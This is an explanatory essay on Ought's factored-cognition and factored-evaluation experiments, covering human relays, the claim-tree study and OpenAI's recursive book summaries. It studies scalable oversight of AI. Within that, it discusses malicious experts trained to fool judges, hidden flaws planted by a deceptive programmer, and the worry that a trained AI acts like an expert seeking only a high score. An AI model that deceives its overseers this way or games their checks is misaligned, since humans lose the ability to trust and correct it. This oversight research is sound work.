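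The Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023) describes a further $225,000 grant to run amplification "with humans as stand-ins for AI". If a group of people could answer a hard question by dividing it up, researchers would have an example for machines to copy.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a tree like HCH in which everyone has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. With only two levels of assistants, the tree contains 10,101 people and takes about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year. Ought could afford only a tiny fraction of such a tree, which limited what all of its experiments could show.

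### Tasks chosen to cause trouble

Ought looked for tasks that seemed hard to divide. It would then propose a general strategy for dividing them and have a group try the strategy out. Easy tasks would have taught it little, since nobody doubts that people can share out a long sum. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* lists five kinds of task, each of which puts particular strain on one ability:

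| Task | Example | Why it is hard to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a book | Why didn't Harry kiss Sally? | The book is too long for any worker to read |
| Fact checking | Is this statement true? | People usually form an overall impression, but the group has to weigh the evidence in explicit steps |
| Early textbook exercises | Show that no formula has length 6 | No worker has time to learn the concepts |
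| Weighing costs and benefits | Which Airbnb should I stay at? | The answer depends on the person asking, so the group has to question them |
| Ordering a to-do list | What should I work on next? | The group has to reason about how to think as well as about the tasks |

The textbook exercise comes from logic. In one common system, a single letter is a formula. You can make a longer formula by adding a "not" and a pair of brackets to one formula, or by joining two formulas with an "and" and a pair of brackets. Both ways add three symbols, so a formula of length 6 would need one part of length 3 or two parts with a total length of 3. No formula has length 2 or 3, so none has length 6. A student who has read the chapter can see this in a few minutes, but a worker who has never heard of formulas has to get the definitions from someone else's notes. These definitions fit in a paragraph, whereas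 an exercise from halfway through the book might depend on weeks of practice.

A strategy had to apply to more than one exercise. In Stuhlmüller's favourite, one worker first asks what approach to take to the problem, and another then asks for the result of following that approach. With more workers on the first question, the group might find a quite different approach. Wentworth's objection that choosing where to divide a problem is the hard part applies fully here, and Stuhlmüller agreed that this kind of reasoning was in some ways the most important thing to test.

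Ought did not expect to prove the full claim even if a group managed all five kinds of task. Very large groups might fail in new ways, for example if a message manipulated some of the workers. But success would make it likely that the method could go much further with a larger budget.

### Questions with their contents hidden

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a multiplication problem. A worker who has to calculate 351 × 5,019 asks one colleague for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019. The answers are 1,505,700 and 250,950. The worker then asks someone to add these to 5,019 and replies with the total, 1,761,669.

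Even in this small example, a real worker who waits for the replies can go on thinking about the question and will use more than their allotted time. Ought preferred to let somebody else take over once the replies arrive. That person combines the answers knowing only what is on the screen.

The screen is also too small for a book, or for a list with a million entries. Ought's solution was to use pointers, the short references to stored text that also appear in the proofs about HCH. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Suppose the group has to check whether the letters a, b, c are in alphabetical order. If the software stores a list as its first letter and a pointer to the rest, the tree of questions might look like this:

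- Is list #1 in order? (#1 opens to "#2, then list #3".)
  - Does #2 come before the first letter of #3? Yes.
  - Is list #3 in order? (#3 opens to "#4, then list #5".)
    - Does #4 come before the first letter of #5? Yes.
    - Is list #5 in order? (#5 opens to "#6, then nothing".) Yes.

The worker at the top needs only two yes answers and never sees a letter. The same would be true for a list of a million letters, though the tree would be a million levels deep.

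Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program that lets people build trees like this one. A worker can ask a subquestion, write in a scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. Opening a pointer ends the worker's turn, and another worker continues with the opened text visible.

Hiding the contents also makes the questions about #1 and #3 look the same to a worker, so the second worker can do exactly what the first one did. Patchwork records what people do and repeats it when the same screen comes up again. After someone has worked through one list, it can do most of the work on the next list automatically. This relies on the assumption that everyone who sees the same screen would take the same action, which is reasonable for copies of one person but doubtful for a group of volunteers.

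Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, took this kind of automation further in a successor program called Affable. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a very simple programming language, by asking and answering questions. Ought reports that the software could then run every other program in that language without human help. This works like Turing's relay of clerks, except that the software records the steps so that no one has to repeat them.

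### Reading tests at ninety seconds a turn

For experiments with groups, Ought used Mosaic, a web application that Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built. It shows each participant one question, with space for notes and subquestions, and hides the rest of the tree of questions. The person working on the top question has a time budget and gives part of it to each subquestion. The people working on a subquestion can divide their share further.

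In mid-2018, Ought said it had run only informal tests in which one person filled every role. These tests can mislead because a person who has seen the whole problem can't forget it when working on a subquestion. Ought planned to have a human manager hand out the questions to a real group, but the manager's job was harder than expected, and Ought had to delay the experiments until software could do it.

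In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of them, the groups worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per turn. One person alone needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

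Some of this slowness came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. Participants also disagreed about basics, such as whether to use their whole time budget or return some of it. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time. It judged that dividing the work had been "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that its experiments with reading-comprehension questions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

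Ought's experiments seem to have mostly measured the overhead of handing over work. Every participant could already read English and had years of practice at tests like the ones used, so nobody had to learn a concept that takes months to understand.

Mistakes in a tree are also hard to correct. If the person at the top misunderstands the question, good work below is wasted, and nobody can improve a reply once it has been sent. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* reports that this kind of question-answering was challenging in practice, and proposes letting people return to any part of the tree and edit it. A group could start with the answer "I don't know" and improve it a little with each visit.

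### Programming in relay

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Christiano's 2018 paper on amplification, had suggested a simpler game that needs no tree. The first player receives a programming puzzle by email, works on it for ten minutes and writes the email that the second player will receive. The chain continues with new players until one finds the answer.

His example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. The digits of 345³, which is 41,063,625, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve it. He doubted he would get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours.

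He imagined that the first player might think of three approaches and list four tasks at the top of the email. The first three would be to investigate and summarize each approach, and the fourth would be to read the summaries and pursue the best one. Other players could spend their turns shortening the notes. He was curious how the overhead would change with the length of a turn, since ten-second turns seemed hopeless and two-week turns fairly easy. He expected some work, such as building the visible part of a website, to take less than twice as long with ten-minute turns, provided the programmers had similar styles.

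Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle that earlier players had worked on, and players did not have to divide it in any particular way. They shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and checked their answers on Project Euler's website. Together, 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

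Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. Four of the chains show how much the relay varied:

| Puzzle | Turns | Time, at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
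| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

The first chain was about as fast as a person working alone. The last chain took four to twenty times as long as a solo player was expected to need, and still failed.

Four successes out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because most of the puzzles received very little work. At ten minutes a turn, 48 hours is 288 turns. The longest chain took 41 of them, which leaves an average of about six turns, or one hour, for each of the other puzzles. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five people. Suppose a puzzle takes one person an hour and every newcomer spends six minutes catching up. Each turn then adds four minutes of progress, so the relay needs 15 turns. After six turns, the relay would be less than halfway through, even if everybody worked well.

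Catching up was often the main difficulty. One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few puzzles the same player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The people writing the imaginary relativity textbook risked the same problem, but here it arose even on puzzles that take an hour and a half at most.

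The same player made the most progress when the notes described a task that didn't depend on the rest of the work. In a puzzle about primes, for instance, someone had worked out that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Finding mistakes was much harder to turn into a separate task, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

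Players gradually learned to help those who came after them. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends so a newcomer could tell which notes to skip. Some spent their whole turn tidying up. Ought found that people needed several attempts to get used to this, because their instinct was to get as far as they could with the puzzle in their own ten minutes, and the average player had fewer than three turns (288 turns among 103 people).

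### One wrong line

The 41-player chain shows how a small error can persist through many handovers. The puzzle was to count the pandigital step numbers below 10⁴⁰. A step number is a number whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45,656, and it is pandigital if it contains every digit from 0 to 9. There are far too many candidates to check one by one.

The group's program therefore kept a record of which digits had appeared so far, with a yes or no for each. One line set the entry for a number's first digit to "no", so the program would have treated 9,876,543,210 as having no 9, although it contains every digit. The mistake stayed in the code until the last player, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably explains the failure. The program had grown so large that nobody could understand it and search it for errors in ten minutes.

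A program, like a proof, can fail because of one wrong line, but this chain might have succeeded with a better strategy. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9,876,543,210, so a player could have had the program count the ten-digit cases and checked whether it returned 1. That check is short and doesn't require understanding the rest of the code. Ought picked out writing tests for separate parts as a helpful habit, along with planning the next person's turn and keeping a list of tasks. It had no evidence yet that these were the best strategies.

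The result is also uncertain because nobody gave the same puzzles to comparable programmers working alone, so the solo times are only estimates. Ought also points out that the volunteers varied greatly in skill and that some couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time, so a chain's failure may have had nothing to do with the time limit. The volunteers were also strangers who couldn't judge how far to trust the code they inherited, whereas copies of one skilled programmer would share a style and know their own typical mistakes.

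Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on puzzles like these. Goldhaber later said he didn't think they could conclude much about the larger scientific question. He had learned more about design, for instance that software should let each player hide details the next player doesn't need.

### Trees too large to finish

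A tree can multiply the work at every level, whereas a relay adds ten minutes at a time. Stuhlmüller gave an example of how quickly the work in a tree can become unmanageable. If workers use their own knowledge of English to interpret a sentence, the method will fail in any language that none of them speaks. To avoid this, the group could try to work out the sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases in it.

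A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases, counting every unbroken run of one or more words. These form 21,945 pairs. At 90 seconds a pair, one sentence takes about 550 hours. A sentence of 40 words contains 820 phrases and 335,790 pairs, and takes about 8,400 hours. If software handled nine tenths of the pairs, the longer sentence would still need about 840 hours of human work.

Stuhlmüller accepted such numbers in principle, because distillation is meant to make the full tree unnecessary. But in an experiment with people, someone has to do every piece. Ought could have kept its trees small by letting workers rely on what they already knew, but then it would have learned little about problems beyond the workers' own knowledge.

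Ought first tried to get around this with "oracles", participants who had full background information and unlimited time. An oracle directly answered any subquestion that the group could obviously have handled by dividing it further, and the other participants concentrated on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of work, but the result then depends on someone's opinion about which branches are safe to skip, and a branch that looks routine might contain the one piece that people can't divide.

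One could guard against that by letting an opponent choose the branches and rewarding the opponent for finding a place where the division fails. Ought realised that an experiment with oracles and opponents was already close to factored evaluation, in which a group divides up the work of judging answers that experts have produced. It switched to factored evaluation in March 2019.

Ought had other reasons besides the size of the trees. It argued that if experts or trained systems can already give good answers, using them makes more sense than rebuilding their abilities from ten-minute pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And a group that judges answers can tell a model in training which of two attempts is better, while a group that only produces answers gives the model an example to copy but no measure of how bad an almost correct answer is.

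These are good reasons for someone who wants to train AI systems, but they left open the original question of whether people could produce answers by dividing the work. Ought stopped concentrating on that question before it had an experiment that could settle it.

### What a failure could show

In a reply to a reader, Stuhlmüller wrote that the purpose of the early experiments was to get good feedback on the set-up, which was changing from week to week. He did not regard them as tests of the claim, and he thought it would have been a mistake for Ought to stop at any point and run the current version with many more people. In a talk in June 2019, he said that many experiments in this area are "busy work" from which one learns nothing about the question of interest, and that it had taken about six months to arrive at a better design.

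A small calculation shows why he might prefer to wait. Suppose you think a certain kind of task is equally likely to be divisible or not, and you expect an untrained team to fail 90% of the time if the task is divisible and 98% of the time if it isn't. If the team fails, your confidence that the task is divisible falls from 50% to 48%. If the team succeeds, it rises to 83%. These numbers are invented, but in any experiment where the team is likely to fail whether or not the task is divisible, a failure should change your confidence less than a success would.

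A reader who discussed Ought's work said that Ought had looked for tasks where success would support a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use), rather than tasks where failure would show that dividing the work can't succeed.

The two aims need opposite designs. Strict rules help a safety case. If every worker sees only a small, isolated piece, people have inspected every step of the reasoning, and no worker can pursue a hidden plan across the whole project. For a refutation, the team should have every advantage: skilled members who know each other, longer turns, free discussion of strategy and months of practice. If such a team still couldn't match one of its own members working alone, it would be hard to blame the rules or the players. The relay had looser rules than Mosaic, but its players were strangers, so neither a success nor a failure would have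 been decisive.

The same reader did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises with these methods alone, and thought Ought hadn't expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about reaching larger trees of subtasks by storing and reusing earlier work or by automating some of the dividing of tasks. In this reader's view, Christiano's plan could still work even if Harth won his bet that Ought would fail at the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook.

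That defence is reasonable, given that Ought's groups had tens of hours and the plan involves the equivalent of millions. But it makes the claim harder to test. If a failure at 48 hours can be excused because the group was too small, so can a failure at 4,800 hours. A defender should be able to say in advance how performance ought to improve as groups grow. One useful experiment would be to give the same trained team two, four and eight times as many turns on puzzles that each member can solve alone. If the share of solved puzzles kept rising, that would suggest larger groups can make up for the effort lost in handing over work. If it levelled off because newcomers spent their turns reading, that would suggest the ceiling that Harth and Yudkowsky predicted.

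Even if the relay had succeeded, it would have been modest evidence for Christiano's full claim, which is about problems that no member could solve alone. Any one of the better players could have solved most of these puzzles in an hour and a half, so a chain that solved them would have shown an ability that its members already had. Stuhlmüller separated the question of whether a divided group can match one person working over time from the question of whether larger groups can go on to exceed any other systematic method. Ought's experiments on producing answers addressed the first question but ended before Ought had answered it.

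## Ought's experiments on dividing the checking of an answer

Factored evaluation, the approach Ought turned to next, makes sense only if judging an answer is easier than producing it, and in everyday life it often is. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly check whether it works.

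*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that this intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Some other problems are harder to check than to solve. For example, anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A judge can often avoid this difficulty by rejecting any confusing program and asking for a simpler one.

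That works less well against a programmer who wants to deceive the judge. A visitor can see that a website loads, but one hidden flaw could expose everyone's passwords, and the judge might have to read every line of code to find it. Checking becomes easy again if a second expert points to the flaw, because the judge then only has to check that one place. If the second expert finds nothing, the judge still can't be sure the code is safe.

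In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared judging with answering by giving 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. One participant answered a question directly, another read two such answers before choosing, and a third read two answers and two critiques of them. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% in mathematics, and from 49% to 58% to 61% in English reading. Much of the gain came from the third participant drawing on the work of four others, since a majority vote among five direct answers scored 82% in mathematics and 56% in English. Nobody in these trials tried to mislead the judge, and everyone could read the whole question, whereas Ought wanted to know what happens when neither is true.

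### A judge who can't read the review

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a written version of Stuhlmüller's June 2019 talk, explains the method using a decision about laser eye surgery. One expert advises against the surgery because of possible complications, while another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. A patient can't tell which advice is better, but could read ten Reddit posts about the surgery and see which of two experts had summarised them correctly. With summaries they trust, the patient can judge which of two lists of factors is more sensible, then which comparison of the options on those factors is more accurate, and finally which recommendation follows.

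The test needed experts who knew much more than the judge. Ought created this gap artificially by giving the experts a text that the judge wasn't allowed to read. Ought described the rules in October 2019:

- The judge has to answer a question about a text, such as what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thinks of an album.
- Two experts read the whole review, and each proposes an answer. One is honest. The other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong.
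- The judge can read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, and can ask the experts up to six questions.
- Each question starts a new game, in which a different judge chooses between the two experts' answers under the same limits.
- Neither expert can invent a quotation or lie about where it appears in the review.

A branch of the game ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking any questions. The quotations are the only things a judge can trust without checking, so every chain of questions has to lead back to them.

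Stuhlmüller showed how this might work with a question about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert says the plan could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it, and the other says it had fundamental problems. A judge who has never heard of the project asks for the best argument and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat out of the same material. A second judge has to decide how strong this argument is and asks whether the presenters thought the material would work for a full-sized ship. A third judge sees two quotations. One says the material was bulletproof, and the other says the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The third judge can easily pick the more relevant quotation without knowing anything else about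 the project.

Ought paid the malicious experts based on whether they fooled the judge. It simply asked the honest experts to be as accurate as they could, although Stuhlmüller expected to reward them too in the long run.

Christiano argued for these experiments on the grounds that a trained AI system behaves, at best, like an expert who cares only about getting a high score. An employer who can't tell a human expert's good work from bad has the same problem, so researchers can study it without AI. If some way of dividing the judging gave human experts a reason to reveal what they knew, developers could later replace the participants with AI systems. Christiano wanted the method to work well on a large scale before AI systems became capable enough to take part.

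He called the limit on reading a warm-up for the harder case, in which an expert knows things that nobody could explain to the judge in a reasonable time. A judge who hasn't read an album review is missing facts but would understand any sentence of it, whereas a judge who knows no physics might not understand even the quotations. Ought planned to widen the gap in knowledge between experts and judges in stages, first giving the experts whole books, then letting them use Google, and eventually recruiting experts whose concepts the judges had no hope of learning. It never got as far as testing judges who lacked the concepts.

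### What the players learned in 2019

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, even for reviews. It had expected good strategies to emerge as more people played and learned from winning and losing. Players developed tactics, but many depended on the exact rules or on the habits of music reviewers, and Ought wanted strategies that would work for other questions too. Its employees also found it difficult to think of such strategies. They concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full time, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic.

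Four of the strategies from this period were:

| Strategy | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Claim Validation | Splits each answer into separate claims and asks for evidence for each, and for arguments about whose evidence is better |
| Malicious Credences | Asks both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts may mislead, and what evidence would help most |
| What procedure should I use? | Asks the experts how to decide between the answers, and then follows that procedure |
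| Factored Justification | Asks for a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, and then checks both |

Ought thought that all four had promising elements but none was enough alone. The third, which Christiano and the researcher William Saunders proposed, is the most general. But it moves the difficulty to judging the procedure, because the malicious expert can recommend a bad one and somebody then has to recognise it as bad.

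Careless mistakes were another problem. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore started giving the same task to several people and having them vote.

The trees also grew too large, as they had when groups produced answers. One game ran for more than two months without reaching a decision on the main question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. The rules allow far larger trees. If every judge asks six questions, the first two levels contain 6 + 36 = 42 questions, and a third would add 216 more, which would take about a thousand assignments at the same rate.

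To finish more games, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This saves work in the same way as the theorem about debate, where the judge checks one row of a huge table. It works if the honest expert knows which branch contains the mistake. An expert who has read a short review usually knows this, but in the physics debates that produced obfuscated arguments, the honest debater often didn't know where the mistake was.

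Ought also stopped relying on players to discover strategies. Its staff would instead design the strategies and test them in small parts, starting with trees that had only one layer.

### Forty-nine claims about films

Saunders and four colleagues at Ought published the resulting study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. They dropped the back-and-forth questioning and had an expert write the whole argument in advance. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, whereas in most debates the judge reads the entire exchange before deciding.

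For each trial, the expert read a review from the film critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. One claim was that a film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that might undermine each step of the argument.

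Judges saw these arguments, called claim trees, in three versions. At depth 0 they saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with several subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed.

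At least four people judged each step and gave a probability that it was valid. The researchers combined these probabilities by taking a chosen percentile, such as the 25th. If four judges said 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if this value was above a chosen threshold, and the whole tree counted as true only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 trees, of which 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments in all, including 1,552 at depth 2, where a tree had 4.2 steps on average. The researchers cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, they looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least about 80% of the accepted claims true:

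| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees because they include two that the researchers left out at depth 2.

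Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. At depth 2 the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, so precision was 10/11, or 0.91. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, which was 10/24, or 0.42. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The judges correctly accepted 10 claims and correctly rejected 24, so accuracy was 34/49, or 0.69. Answering "false" every time would have been right for 25 of the 49 claims, or 0.51, which is nine fewer than the judges got right.

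There were so few claims that accepting two more false ones would have lowered the judges' precision from 0.91 to 0.77 (10/13).

### Settings chosen after the fact

A bigger weakness is that the researchers chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. The depth-0 row shows how much this can inflate a result. Judges there had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. With the best settings, the same judges still reached perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55. A fair test would have used one set of trees to choose the settings and a new set to measure performance.

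Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that Ought published:

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

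The last row uses the middle judgment and is barely better than always answering "false". The best results came from the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as taking the lowest judgment for each step. An average tree received about 32 judgments, so under this rule a single sceptic could usually get a claim rejected.

This worked better than a middle value because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Their judgments still helped distinguish false claims from true ones. Nine trees for false claims had at least one step whose 25th percentile was below 25%, compared with only one tree for a true claim.

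We can't tell from the study whether subclaims helped. At depth 2, one more true claim and one fewer false claim were accepted than at depth 1, and the researchers had tuned the two depths separately. Judges of the main claim at depth 2 could also see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. The researchers said their results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly.

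### The high-school activists

The researchers also examined individual mistakes, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They discussed nine false claims that the judges had accepted, one more than the published rates imply. One was that *The East*, a film about an anarchist group that takes revenge on corporations, "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported this claim with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats".

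Someone who reads only these words could reasonably picture teenagers. The rest of the review makes clear that the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults. One member of the group, for instance, trained at Stanford and used to be an aid worker. But the second expert had only about 200 characters for quotations against the claim, and no short passage gives the activists' ages. A judge who read only about the aid worker might take him for the adult leader of a teenage group.

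In the pattern Ought describes, the supporting quotation alone makes such a claim more than 60% likely, but the whole review makes it less than 10% likely. The missing context therefore has to shift the odds from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, a factor of more than 13.5. Suppose each detail in the review that suggests an adult halves the odds. The second expert would then need to fit four of these details, each with enough surrounding text to make sense, into about 35 words. The details are scattered through a review of around 5,000 characters.

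This was partly a fault of the rules. The researchers proposed letting the second expert make a claim, such as "the activists are adults", and support it with quotations. The first expert could then challenge that claim. Several judges could share the reading of the scattered details, and the one who judged the main claim would see only the conclusion. This requires a deeper tree, so the failure at depth 2 is weak evidence that such a claim can't be judged in pieces.

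Another mistake involved something missing from the review. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The judges didn't notice that nothing in the review connected the two. The reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because no quotation from the review would show that the connection was missing.

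In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated. In the example about China, checking the step from the subclaims to the main claim required reading several sentences together carefully, which is the kind of work that dividing the task was supposed to remove.

The judges also rejected 12 true claims. In five of these cases it was doubtful whether the claim was true, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the rejections. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. In one review, a long passage describes how a woman called Ruth suffers one indignity after another until she snaps. The passage makes the film sound good, although no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. The weakest-link rule handles an argument made of many mild hints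 poorly, because a judge who sees one hint at a time can reasonably find each unconvincing.

### Deeper trees

Ought hoped to show eventually that a tree of depth 5 could reliably settle more claims than a tree of depth 2, and that judges could evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Its results give some idea of how much each step would have to improve.

With the best settings at depth 2, a true claim passed 42% of the time and had about 4.2 steps. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, each would have passed about 81% of the time (0.81^4.2 is roughly 0.42). A tree with 3.2 subclaims per claim, the average here, would have about 150 steps at depth 5. At that rate, the chance that all of them pass would be less than one in a trillion. For 42% of true claims to still pass, each step would have to pass 99.4% of the time.

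This calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, because failures tended to occur together in badly written trees and the steps of a deeper tree should be simpler. The experts could also follow a single path, as in Most Interesting Branch, and judges would then evaluate only five steps. With an 81% chance of passing each step, a true claim would pass about 35% of the time, or less often if the malicious expert could predict which step the judges would doubt. But the calculation shows that adding levels won't help unless judges also become much more reliable at each level. Otherwise, the rule that kept false claims out of small trees by letting one sceptic veto a claim would reject nearly every true claim in a large tree.

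The study also doesn't show how well the method would work on claims that need a long chain of inference. The members of Ought's staff who wrote the claims and the trees had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree, and all the claims were close to the content of the review. These staff members knew the purpose of the experiment, but the mixed results suggest that they did not simply choose easy cases. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although the researchers tried to avoid this and discarded judgments from people who said it had influenced them.

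Wen and colleagues later tested one more level of judging. A participant who read critiques of critiques answered 60 of 64 mathematics questions correctly, compared with 58 at the level below, and 43 of 64 English questions, compared with 39. When people judged the work of AI models on questions where the models did better than the participants, accuracy fell at the extra level in three of four comparisons. Participants could always see everything from the earlier levels, so the experiments don't test whether people can judge a long argument when each of them sees only a small part.

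In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller said he hoped to get "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year, at least for limited kinds of question. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, January 2020) announced the claim-tree study to other alignment researchers. Wei Dai later commented that the study's results did not seem very conclusive. He could find no later report, so he asked what had happened to the further experiments. By then Ought had turned to language models, which could do many more small tasks than the people it had hired.

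## Experiments in which machines do the divided work

Machines remove the obstacle that stopped Ought's groups, because a computer can finish trees of subtasks that are far too large for volunteers. But when a group of machines succeeds at a task that a programmer divided well, the programmer has already done what critics such as Wentworth consider the hardest part.

### Five puzzles and a fixed program

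In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, the researchers specified how every problem was divided. In one of the five toy problems, the learning system X received a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to find where a given item would be after some number of shuffles. To find its position after 13 shuffles, a hand-written program used X to get its position after six, used X again to get the position six shuffles later, and then looked up the effect of one more shuffle.

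X learned from answers that the program had assembled out of X's own earlier answers, and was never given the correct answers to whole questions, so mistakes could have reinforced each other. Christiano and colleagues found that X still learned almost as fast as a system trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The system trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. For X, they had to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second network learned to imitate it, and a human expert could perhaps divide that many questions, though not tens of millions.

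Another problem shows that a useful subquestion doesn't have to be smaller than the original question. X had to choose the first step on the shortest route between two points in a network. The program gave X the same question again, compared the answer with another candidate, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. X could improve this way because comparing two candidates is easier than finding the best one.

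These results support distillation, but they cover only problems for which somebody already has a correct division.

### Books in pieces

OpenAI next tried a task that people actually do. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so a fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left.

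People wrote example summaries and chose between the model's attempts. They compared each attempt only with the text it summarized, so they could supervise the summary of a book without reading the book. The researchers estimated that each example would cost over 50 times as much to collect from people who read whole books.

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, as some human summaries did, but the model's average was well below the human average. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because errors from the lower levels accumulated.

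Dividing the work directly caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Showing it more of the chapter would probably fix this. Errors are harder to fix when resentment builds up through small details across a whole book, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same trouble with film reviews in which the evidence was many mild hints.

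Training on the upper levels of the tree helped little. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected that errors from the lower levels were harming the training, and acknowledged that they had chosen the order of training ad hoc. The result is discouraging for a plan in which each level builds on the one below, but a better training method might have changed it.

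### From Ought's volunteers to Elicit

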